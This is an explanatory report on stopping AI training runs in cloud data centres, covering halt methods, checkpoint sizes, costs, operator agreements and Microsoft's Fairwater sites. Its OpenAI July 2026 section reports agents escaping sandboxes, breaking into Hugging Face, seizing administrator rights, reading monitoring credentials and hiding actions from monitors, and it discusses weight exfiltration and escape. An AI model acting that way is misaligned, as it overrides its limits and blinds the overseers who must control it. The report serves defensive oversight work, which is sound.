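# Emergency halts for AI training runs in rented data centres: named facilities and agreements with cloud operators

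## How a large cloud training run is stopped, and who can stop it

A training run is one continuous job that trains a large AI model on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Many developers rent the chips from a cloud operator, a company that runs data centres and hires out the machines inside. An emergency halt is an unscheduled stop to a training run. A developer might order one because the model has started breaking into outside systems, an intruder is copying the model, or the monitoring software has failed and nobody can tell what the model is doing. OpenAI halted some of its own models in July 2026.

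A developer can prepare for an emergency halt in two ways before the run starts. It can keep the run inside a short list of data centres fixed in advance, which this report calls named facilities. It can also get the cloud operator to agree to cut off the hardware on request, without going through the developer's own account.

The list of facilities matters because strong AI systems run across many computers, so "there's no single plug to pull," as Axios observed in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. A developer that does not know which buildings its run occupies cannot be sure it has stopped the whole run. The agreement with the cloud operator matters because the developer's own means of stopping the run can fail, possibly in the same emergency that makes a halt necessary.

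### The layers of a rented run

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines three units of hardware. A node is a single computer, which may hold several AI chips. A cluster is a group of linked nodes that work on one job, and a data centre is the facility that houses and supports clusters. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents Nvidia's H100 chips mostly in nodes of eight, according to its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. At eight per node, a run on 100,000 H100s would occupy 12,500 nodes.

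The developer has the most control at the top of the software stack, where it runs the job scheduler, the program that assigns work to nodes and starts and ends jobs (Slurm and Kubernetes are common ones). Below the scheduler is the software that creates and configures the machines. In an ordinary cloud rental, the operator runs this software and divides its computers into virtual machines, which the developer starts and stops through its account. Software that manages machines but does none of their actual work is called a control plane, and both the developer and the operator have one.

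In the largest rentals, the developer manages more of the software itself. AI companies dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, which *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) describes as "very often bare metal deals", in which the operator provides physical machines and the developer installs most of the software. The operator still owns the hardware, but it may have no software on the machines that can end a job cleanly.

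The cluster has two networks. One links the chips, which exchange results continually during training. The other connects the cluster to storage, the developer's offices and the internet. The developer usually writes the access rules for its own part of the network, but the operator owns the switches and can close a connection even if those rules allow it. Similarly, the developer decides who may read its stored files, but the operator owns the disks, which may be in a different building from the chips.

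The operator controls the power supply to each rack, the cabinet that holds the nodes. It also controls the main supply if it owns the building. In a leased building, the landlord's staff may control the main breakers, and a developer's agreement with the operator does not automatically bind the landlord.

The chain is longer in deals SemiAnalysis describes, where a giant cloud company rents capacity from a smaller cloud and resells it to an AI developer. The developer's contract is then with a company whose employees may never touch the machines. A promise to shut off the hardware within minutes is of little use unless it extends to the people who can do so.

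The operator's view of what a customer is running is also limited. Heim and colleagues rate it "highly feasible" for a cloud company to revoke a customer's access to hardware, and note that cloud companies do this widely. In their assessment, however, an operator cannot currently act against one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. They were writing about cloud companies that enforce rules against a customer, but the same limit applies when the customer asks for the halt, so the developer has to tell the operator which accounts and machines hold the run.

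Customers book AWS's reserved clusters by region, and AWS then automatically places the machines close together, according to its *Capacity Blocks for ML*. A region can contain many buildings, so a developer that wants to name facilities in its agreement would have to ask for the addresses and for a promise that the machines will stay there.

### From ending the job to cutting the building

The table lists the possible halts from mildest to most drastic. The times are rough engineering estimates for the technical step alone, not the time people need to decide.

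| Halt | What stops | How fast | What survives | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the job | The training program | Seconds to minutes | Machines, stored files, other jobs | Load the last checkpoint and resubmit the job |
| Revoke credentials | New logins, new machines, access to storage | Minutes, or an hour and more if old passes stay valid | Programs already running | Issue new credentials |
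| Isolate the network | Outside traffic; training too, if the inner links go | Seconds to minutes | Machines and the contents of their memory | Reopen the links; reload a checkpoint if training stopped |
| Switch off machines remotely | All computing on them | Minutes for thousands of nodes | Stored files | Boot and test the nodes, then reload |
| Cut rack power | The nodes and any network equipment in the rack | Minutes by remote switch, hours by hand | Stored files, usually in other racks | As above, plus repairs to parts that fail on power-up |
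| Cut building power | Everything inside, including cooling and other customers' work | Minutes to hours, depending on backup power | Data on disks, copies elsewhere | Hours to days, in stages |

Ending the job is the gentlest option, but the run may restart within minutes unless the developer first turns off automatic restarts. Hardware breaks so often in large runs that developers build them to survive sudden stops. *BitSnap* (2025) gives a figure of eight crashes a day for the training of Meta's LLaMA 3.1. Many training systems therefore restart a dead job automatically, whether it ended because of a crash or an emergency halt.

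Ending the job may also leave part of the run going. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks during training and learns from the results. These attempts, called rollouts, often run on different machines from those that update the model. If the developer stops only the machines doing the updates, copies of the model can keep acting in the rollouts. The rollout machines are the most important ones to stop when the emergency is caused by something the model is doing.

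Revoking credentials does not stop a training run immediately, because a chip that is already calculating does not need to log in again. The run continues until it next has to open a file or save its progress. Revocation is better at preventing spread, because an intruder (or a model) with cancelled credentials cannot rent more machines. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that works this way, according to Axios. An operator can halt a single AI agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft built it for AI agents used in businesses, not for training runs.

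A developer can cut only the cluster's outside connection, or also cut the links between its chips. If it cuts only the outside connection, training continues for a while, but the model can no longer reach other systems, and investigators can still examine the machines' memory. This makes it an attractive first step against a model that is attacking other systems. If the developer also cuts the internal links, the chips can no longer combine their results and training stalls almost at once.

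Switching off the machines erases everything in memory, including evidence. Most servers contain a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, which can turn the main machine off even when its operating system has crashed or is under someone else's control. The controller has its own network connection, which provides an out-of-band channel, meaning a way to reach equipment without relying on the systems being shut down. This protection works only if the management network also has its own logins.

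Cutting power is the crudest way to stop a run and not always the quickest. AWS rents Nvidia's GB200 chips in systems of up to 72. At 72 chips to a rack, 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 racks, and switching off that many by hand would be slow. Disconnecting the building from the grid is not enough to stop the chips, because the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries, keeps them running until generators start. Someone has to disable the backup power as well.

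### Checkpoints, and why the model survives

None of these halts deletes the model. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to resume the run from that point. Its most important part is the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

A checkpoint also holds the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, or number, in the model. Leaving these out would save space, but the run would resume badly. *LLMTailor* (2026) warns of large spikes and noisy updates, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats the optimizer state as essential to a successful restart.

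The size of a checkpoint is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes stored for each. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, store 12 bytes: four for the weight and four for each of the two averages. Their checkpoint for a model of 166.7 billion parameters took up 1,863 GiB, or 2.0 terabytes, almost exactly what the formula predicts. Some systems also store a second, 16-bit copy of the weights, which adds two bytes and gives the total of 14 in *TierCheck* (2026). For a model of one trillion parameters:

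- at 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint is 12 terabytes;
- at 14 bytes per parameter, it is 14 terabytes;
- the 16-bit weights alone, which are enough to run the model but not to resume training properly, are 2 terabytes.

Two terabytes fit on a solid-state drive that anyone can buy. A developer that saves every 30 minutes produces 48 checkpoints a day. If it keeps them all, they take up 576 terabytes, at the lower figure of 12 terabytes each. It may well hold copies in more than one place.

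Resuming the training elsewhere takes more hardware, though less than one might expect from the size of the original run. Tao and colleagues ran training tests of a 1.2-trillion-parameter model on 512 chips, about half of one per cent of the 100,000 in the example below. Their model was sparse, meaning that it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each piece of text, and training on so few chips would be far slower. They also designed their checkpoints so that a run can resume on a different arrangement of machines, but they report no measured test of this. A halt at the named facilities therefore stops the run only at those facilities. If the worry is theft, or a model that has copied itself, the developer also has to know where every checkpoint is and who can read it.

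### What a halt costs

Suppose a run uses *N* chips at a price of *p* dollars per chip-hour and saves a checkpoint every *T* hours, and that a halt keeps it idle for *h* hours, restart included. If the halt comes at a random moment between two checkpoints, it destroys half an interval's work on average. The expected cost is then:

**Cost = *N* × *p* × (*T*/2 + *h*)**

If a training run uses 100,000 H100 chips and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a halt loses an average of 15 minutes of work on every chip, or 25,000 chip-hours. AWS's price in most US regions was $5.191 per chip-hour under rates that, according to the Miami Herald, took effect on 1 July 2026. At that price, the average loss is about $130,000, and a halt just before a save loses twice as much. Each hour the chips sit idle costs about $519,000, and each day about $12.5 million.

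These are list prices for short reservations, and a developer renting 100,000 chips for years would negotiate its own. SemiAnalysis put one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. Nebius, a smaller cloud, was due to charge $4.50 on demand from October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists AWS at $5.97, so AWS appears to have raised its price since the summer. Newer chips cost more per hour but also do more work per hour.

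| Chip and price basis | Price per chip-hour | Expected work lost | One idle hour | One idle day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $59,000 | $235,000 | $5.6 million |
| H100, Nebius on demand, October 2026 | $4.50 | $113,000 | $450,000 | $10.8 million |
| H100, Amazon list price, July 2026 | $5.191 | $130,000 | $519,000 | $12.5 million |
| GB200 system, Amazon list price, July 2026 | $10.582 | $265,000 | $1.06 million | $25.4 million |
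| B300, Amazon list price, July 2026 | $14.04 | $351,000 | $1.40 million | $33.7 million |

At any of these prices, the lost work is about one per cent of the cost of a one-day halt. Nearly all the cost is rent for idle chips, which the developer pays whether or not they run. AWS, for example, charges its reservation fee in advance. More frequent checkpoints would therefore save very little, whereas restarting faster or recognising false alarms sooner would save a lot. The formula leaves out staff time and the commercial cost of a late model, which could well be larger than the rent.

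It also shows the value of saving before stopping. A save that blocks training takes 30 to 60 seconds for a model of 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A minute of the example run costs about $8,700 at the July price, while stopping without a save means an expected loss of $130,000. A larger model might need longer. By default, Slurm and Kubernetes give a program only 30 seconds to finish before they kill it, so the developer would have to change that setting beforehand. In a real emergency, the decision to save depends on whether the model can safely run for another minute, not on the money.

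### Two hands on the switch

In a developer-side stop, the developer halts the run with its own software and account permissions. It can end the job, cancel credentials, change its network rules or shut down its virtual machines. In an operator-side cut, the cloud operator halts the run by removing machines, network or power, without using the developer's account.

The developer should normally be the first to stop a run, because it knows which jobs belong to the run, can save the work, and need not disturb anything else. It need not be slow either. Axios reports that under OpenAI's revised procedure, an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Checking the alarm can therefore take much longer than ending a job, which takes seconds, and a second switch at the cloud operator would not shorten that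 check.

The case for the second switch is that the developer's control plane may be unavailable or untrustworthy. It is unavailable if the login system is down or an attacker has locked the administrators out. It is worse if an intruder or a model has obtained administrator rights, because either could restart the job under another name or make the console show a halt that never happened. The developer could not then trust its own console to confirm that the run had stopped, but the operator could check whether the machines were still drawing power and sending traffic.

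Cloud companies may not offer such a cut by default. When AWS detects a fault in one of its reserved multi-node systems, it notifies the customer but generally leaves the machines running to avoid disrupting the work. A customer that wants a repair has to shut the machines down itself and then file a support case. This process is sensible for hardware faults, but it doesn't help a customer that has lost control of its account.

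An agreement would have to settle who may ask for the cut and how the operator checks that the request is genuine. If requests travel through the developer's ordinary email or support account, whoever has taken over the developer's systems can block or forge them. At the July price, a forged request would waste about half a million dollars an hour. The two companies need an out-of-band channel for people as well as machines, such as telephone numbers and codes exchanged before the run begins. The operator's staff also need a way to act without the software the developer would have used, because an outage in a shared cloud control plane would disable both switches.

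## OpenAI's halt of its own models in July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. After an alert from its monitoring, OpenAI took ten days to shut down the model family mainly responsible, counting to the last running copy it has reported. The incident shows how long a developer can take to stop its own models, because OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives many of the times to the minute.

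The first runs OpenAI stopped were tests rather than training runs. They were part of ExploitGym, which evaluates whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Many agents (copies of a model that can use tools and take actions) worked on separate tasks, each in its own sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to be closed off from the internet. Stopping a test like this loses little work compared with stopping a large training run, because the test doesn't update the model's weights.

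The case is still relevant to training because OpenAI ran training and evaluation sandboxes on the same container service, and agents had already found ways around its restrictions during training runs in May and June. Reinforcement-learning rollouts also resemble these tests, since many copies of a model act at once. Most of the July activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running here with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

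### Warnings that did not lead to a halt

In late May, an OpenAI team observed an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the message board or its significance.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a shared software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Because the run was testing hacking ability, a network scan may well have looked like expected behaviour. OpenAI stopped the first runs 22 days later.

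Late on 4 July, the same server failed under heavy use by the agents. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found that someone had gained administrator access to the server. They took it offline, kept its storage for the investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after they opened the incident, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

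OpenAI repaired the server but did not recognise that the models' behaviour was also a problem, so it restarted the same models on the same kind of task. The repair lasted less than two days, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

### From the alert to the last checkpoint

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. The table gives the main steps of the halt, with times in UTC.

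| Date | Event | Time from the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop | 22 days before |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised server offline | 14 days before |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | 12 days before |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Monitoring tool raises the alert | – |
| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets | 2 h 40 min |
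| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete an administrator account created by an agent | 12 h 52 min |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new ExploitGym runs and cuts the sandboxes' outside network access | 1 day |
| 23 July | Staff have reported all work with the model family shut down | 4 days |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and its derivatives | 6 days |
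| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down a leftover checkpoint | 10 days |

Much of the delay came from recognising the emergency, and very little from ending a job. The alert of 19 July concerned unusual activity by internal software accounts, and responders only later connected it to an evaluation.

OpenAI took even longer to connect its agents' activity to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. This was nine days after the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers.

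OpenAI has not published who gave the order on 19 July or how long the decision took, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the five and a half hours was spent investigating and how much was spent deciding who could stop the work. The advice of 27 June is clearer evidence, because responders had already identified the run and the on-call staff could have recommended ending it.

Finding every copy took the longest. It is unclear what was still running on 25 July if staff had shut down the whole family by 23 July, though the derivative models may explain the difference. In a 28 July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the main model as deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers. A day later, the company shut down another checkpoint from the same family that was still handling a little traffic.

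That leftover checkpoint is a good argument for named facilities. OpenAI owned the models, had full access to its own records and was actively searching, yet it still missed a copy. A cloud operator would have done worse, because it has a limited view of its customers' work. If OpenAI had kept the model family and all its checkpoints at a few listed facilities, it would have known where to search. It could also have shut down every machine on the list without first identifying each job.

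Working out what the agents had done was a separate task. Arent, who attended OpenAI's talk on the incident at the Black Hat security conference, reports that a slide gave the size of the review as over seven billion agent trajectories, the step-by-step records of what agents did. The review used over three million GPU-hours, equal to over 30 hours on all 100,000 chips in the earlier example run.

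Almost all of this chronology relies on OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research (2026), two AI safety organisations, sent three people to work at OpenAI for a total of six days, but they concentrated on the models' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Their scope excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the events of 19 July.

### When agents hold administrator rights

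While responders were investigating the 19 July alert, agents gained administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster that OpenAI ran on a managed cloud service. The cluster supported the virtual machines used as sandboxes, so the agents controlled part of the control plane for their own test environment.

The secrets the agents read that afternoon included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents also set up equipment in OpenAI's cloud environment that routes internet traffic to internal servers, which may have exposed some of them to the outside. The cloud service accepted the agents' commands because they came with working OpenAI credentials.

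An agent that aimed to keep running could have used these rights to restart work that responders had ended, or to attempt to lock them out. OpenAI describes no such resistance. The agents were trying to solve their assigned tasks, and the commands worked when responders began ending runs.

But those commands went through systems the agents had already penetrated, and the responders could not have known in advance that the agents would not interfere. This is the best evidence in the incident for an operator-side cut, which would have worked no matter who held administrator rights in OpenAI's account. The operator could also have confirmed the halt independently, when the agents had read credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring.

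However, a cut by the cloud operator would have been useful for only part of the afternoon, because nobody would have requested one before OpenAI recognised the emergency.

OpenAI's technical report, its public statements from July to September, and press accounts of a further statement in October mention no request to a cloud operator to cut off hardware. OpenAI does name other outside help, including the security company CrowdStrike and JFrog, which makes the compromised server software. OpenAI may have asked a cloud operator privately, but as far as the published record shows, it carried out the whole halt itself.

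### The 30-minute rule and other new controls

Since the incident, OpenAI has changed how it handles alerts that may or may not be serious. Automated monitors now check the models' written reasoning and actions for signs such as data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. The most severe alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

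On paper, up to an hour can pass between detection and the decision to stop, which is much faster than in July. If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, the deadline would have been 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. But that alert came from a conventional security tool, and OpenAI might not have classed it as severe. Responders also had to work out which activity to pause.

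The new rule might not have changed the outcome on 27 June, because a deadline helps when staff are uncertain but does little when they are confident in a wrong explanation. The responders had an explanation for what they saw, and they might have dismissed the alert as a false positive well within half an hour.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This claim is based on a retrospective test, and OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitors' ability to catch this type of behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the monitoring overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

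In August, OpenAI was still building several of the controls for ending work quickly:

- **Halting by category.** Responders would be able to find and stop evaluations across the company by type of workload, type of agent or test. This addresses the problem of July, when staff had to track down runs and models over several days.
- **Automatic termination.** The system would end an evaluation if the people it paged did not answer within a short time. OpenAI has not said how short. Its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.
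- **Decision rights.** A written protocol would specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

OpenAI says the first two controls cover evaluations. The monitoring and the 30-minute rule extend to reinforcement-learning training in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. A false alarm during training may leave rented chips idle, which could make the company more reluctant to automate the stop.

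OpenAI has been quicker to automate halts in its products. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors that automatically stop potentially unauthorised activity by Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, when customers use it.

All of these are developer-side controls. They should help OpenAI notice problems and act on them faster, but they leave the company dependent on its own software and accounts. OpenAI has announced no arrangement for a cloud operator to act if those fail.

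### The pauses of August and September

The July halt led to a longer interruption of training. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. However, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company had already suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing new kinds of failure.

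A second concern prolonged the restrictions. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. It limited work on Astra to more secure environments in a month when American lawmakers were already pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) from Rep. Lieu's office.

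OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the halt, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 per cent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The increase made up for about 85 per cent of the reduction. These figures imply that total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2 per cent.

A cloud operator watching power use would have seen almost no change that week, so power use would have been a poor way to verify the halt from outside. To confirm that a particular model had stopped, the operator would have to know which machines were running it and check that they had stopped. A list of named facilities would not be enough if the developer could assign the same chips to other work.

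The August restrictions ended in stages. Smaller-scale work resumed first, under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement-learning run on 28 August, 39 days after shutting down the container service. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Later that month, OpenAI stopped again, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), the company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected that it would have to "hit pause" again.

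Accounts differ on when this pause began. The Los Angeles Times put the decision on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as later counting 11 days to the restart on 1 October, which suggests the pause began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's internet access to 2 September, possibly a misprint for the 20th.

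OpenAI used the pause to test its defences with teams of AI agents instructed to break out. The agents found ways to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed the flaws, barred internet access for frontier training and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting.

The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, from a statement covered in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. In all the published accounts, OpenAI itself decided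 that conditions were safe enough to resume.

### Whether a copy may already run elsewhere

A halt achieves little if the model is already running on someone else's computers. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, sets out a well-known version of this objection associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI. It argues that companies are reluctant to switch off systems that earn money and tend to explain away warning signs. It also argues that a model smarter than people would hide its intentions until it was ready to escape. By the time anyone noticed, it might have moved to a rogue state's data centre or be running smaller copies of itself on stolen computers.

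The July incident supports the point about timing, because the agents had finished breaking into Hugging Face six days before OpenAI's alert. The evidence on companies' reluctance is mixed. OpenAI's staff explained away a warning on 27 June, but the company later stopped valuable training runs and accepted delays to its research. Shutting down a prototype with no customers was also easier than withdrawing a popular product would have been.

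The agents had code running elsewhere. They executed commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. They also kept files in a user's account on another outside service. One of their programs on the Hugging Face servers checked for new instructions every five seconds.

These programs were tools, however, and OpenAI reports no case of the model itself running outside its systems or of anyone copying the weights. The models directing the work remained on hardware available to OpenAI, so stopping them there would have ended new instructions to the programs. But the programs could have stayed in place, and the stolen credentials would have worked until their owners replaced them. A developer halting a model that has reached other companies' systems therefore also has to warn those companies.

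Material that agents leave behind can also cause trouble inside the developer's systems. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found what earlier agents had left on OpenAI's software server and used it to regain administrator access. Ending the original runs would not have prevented this.

The usual reply to MIRI's objection is that a large model needs a large cluster, which is hard to steal or hide. This argument is persuasive for training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An escaped model would struggle to find that much spare hardware, let alone use it unnoticed for three months.

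Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 2 terabytes of weights in a one-trillion-parameter model fit on 25 chips, and four nodes of eight chips each would leave some memory free for running it. Many companies rent that much. A smaller version would need fewer chips, but someone, or the model itself, would first have to make one that was still capable enough to be dangerous.

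The reply still partly holds for running a model, because one copy on four nodes could not do what the agents did in July. OpenAI found that agents mainly drove the incident by using extremely large amounts of computing to reason about their tasks, and that they pooled their discoveries across many separate runs. An escaped copy would be slower and have fewer collaborators, at least until it acquired more hardware, so cutting off the original cluster would be worthwhile even after an escape.

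Copying 2 terabytes of weights at ten gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes. OpenAI's deadline for clearing an alert is 30 minutes, and on 19 July the company took more than five hours to stop the first run. If a model might have access to its own weights, it is therefore safer to close the outside network as soon as a severe alert arrives and investigate afterwards.

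## Keeping a run in named data centres: Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites

Closing the outside network contains a model only if the developer knows which connections lead outside. For a run in one building, these are the building's own external connections. But cloud companies have started to link data centres hundreds of miles apart so that they can share a single training job. Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, are a well-documented example, and they complicate the idea of keeping a run within a short list of named facilities.

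### How a developer would confine a run

The simplest tool is a separate cloud account that holds only the run. Large cloud operators let an administrator block an account from creating machines or storage outside chosen regions (AWS calls this a service control policy). An engineer who tries to start a job in another region then gets an error, as does a model using the engineer's stolen credentials. However, an intruder with administrator rights over the whole organisation can remove the rule. A region is also too broad to serve as a named facility, so the developer still needs the operator to reserve particular machines and list them by building and rack.

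The developer can also limit how fast data leaves the site, since machines that hold the weights rarely need to send out large files. Under a cap of 100 megabits per second, two terabytes of weights would take 44 hours to leave, which gives staff time to respond to an alert. Encrypting the weights also helps if the keys stay on equipment inside the site, because a stolen file is then useless elsewhere. Encryption does not protect weights in use, since the chips need them unencrypted.

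Finally, the developer needs an inventory of checkpoints that records where every copy is, who can read it, and which later models came from it. Software has to maintain the inventory, because a large run can add dozens of entries a day. An inventory like this would have helped OpenAI in July, when it overlooked a checkpoint until the 29th.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) propose similar measures for governments, including moving AI chips into a small number of registered data centres and securing model weights. They rate both measures as needing significant effort to work in practice. A single developer has an easier job than a government because it only has to track its own runs.

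### What confinement gains

Every additional site is another place where a halt can go wrong. If each site had a 95 per cent chance of carrying out a cut correctly at the first attempt, and failures at different sites were independent, a halt across two sites would have a 90 per cent chance of working at both. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, has sketched a run across 23 sites, where the chance of the halt working at every site would be 31 per cent.

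A short list usually also means fewer operators to call, and it makes the halt easier to check. OpenAI's total chip use barely changed in the week after its July halt because other models took over most of the chips. If the developer reserves the listed machines for one run, an inspector only needs to check whether they are all idle.

### Two sites built to train as one

According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the Atlanta site began operating in October 2025 as the second Fairwater site. Microsoft designed the sites to work together on one huge job and finish in weeks what would otherwise take several months. A traditional data centre instead runs many separate applications for many customers. Microsoft says the Fairwater sites will support OpenAI and its own superintelligence team, among others.

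GeekWire puts the distance between the sites at roughly 700 miles, a figure Microsoft's own announcements do not give. Microsoft accepted the distance because land and power were easier to find in separate places. Light in optical fibre would cover it in about six milliseconds. Speed matters because a delay anywhere leaves the rest of the chips idle. The sites communicate over a dedicated network, the AI WAN, which combines cables Microsoft already owned with 120,000 miles of new fibre. The new fibre increased the company's total by more than a quarter in a year.

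In November 2025, Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) presented Atlanta as already connected to the Wisconsin site. But according to Microsoft (2026), equipment in Wisconsin started up in April 2026, and the company did not announce that the facility was fully operational until 23 June. The two sites therefore cannot have shared a full-scale job before the spring of 2026. Microsoft has clearly built the network for such a job, but none of the three announcements names a model that trained across both sites, and it is not publicly known whether any frontier model has.

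### Halting one job in two states

Training across sites usually uses data parallelism. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* explains that each site keeps a copy of the weights and processes its own share of every batch of training data. The sites then exchange results and update their copies together.

If Microsoft cut off only Atlanta, training would stall while Wisconsin waited for Atlanta's results. But the software might treat the missing results as a hardware fault and restart the job in Wisconsin, which would still have a complete copy of the weights. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes similar software, which continues training on the remaining groups of chips when one group fails. A halt therefore has to cover both sites, and somebody has to disable automatic restarts before either site is cut off. Cutting only the fibre between the sites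 would leave two complete copies of the model on working hardware.

The developer also cannot protect the weights by limiting traffic on the fibre between the sites, because data parallelism sends an amount of data comparable to the model across it for every batch. Microsoft has put the capacity of its AI WAN at up to 400 terabits per second. At that rate, two terabytes of weights would cross in 0.04 seconds, and the copy would be hard to distinguish from normal training traffic. The two sites must therefore share one security boundary, with the export limits at its outer edge.

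Restricting a run to named data centres would go against the purpose of Microsoft's AI WAN, which connects the Fairwater sites to older supercomputers and the rest of Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft advertises "dynamic allocation of diverse AI workloads" as a benefit of the network. A developer that wants to keep its run in two named facilities would have to ask Microsoft to turn this flexibility off for that run.

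Microsoft operates both the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites, so a single request could start the power cuts at both. However, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists Microsoft as a tenant in a site built by QTS, a data-centre company, so QTS staff may control the main breakers there. The AI chips in Atlanta have no backup generators or UPS because Microsoft considers the local grid reliable enough. They should stop soon after the grid supply does, although the site has some energy storage to smooth its demand. Satellite images reviewed in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* show backup generators at that site, but not which equipment they supply, so disconnecting the grid could have different effects at the two sites.

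Electricity meters could also be a misleading way to check that a run has stopped. Large training jobs cause sharp swings in power demand, which Microsoft reduces partly with software that adds extra work when activity drops. This extra work could keep power use high after a halt. The halt procedure would need to switch off this software, or the operator would need to check the machines individually.

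### How far a run can spread

Epoch AI's sketch goes much further than Fairwater, placing a hypothetical ten-gigawatt run at 23 sites near gas power stations in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Processing a batch would take about five seconds, and exchanging the results would take about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips were idle during the exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than one per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

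Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses while they can get enough power for them, because long links add points of failure and make the engineering harder. So, at least for now, a developer that keeps its run on one campus is doing roughly what it would choose to do anyway.

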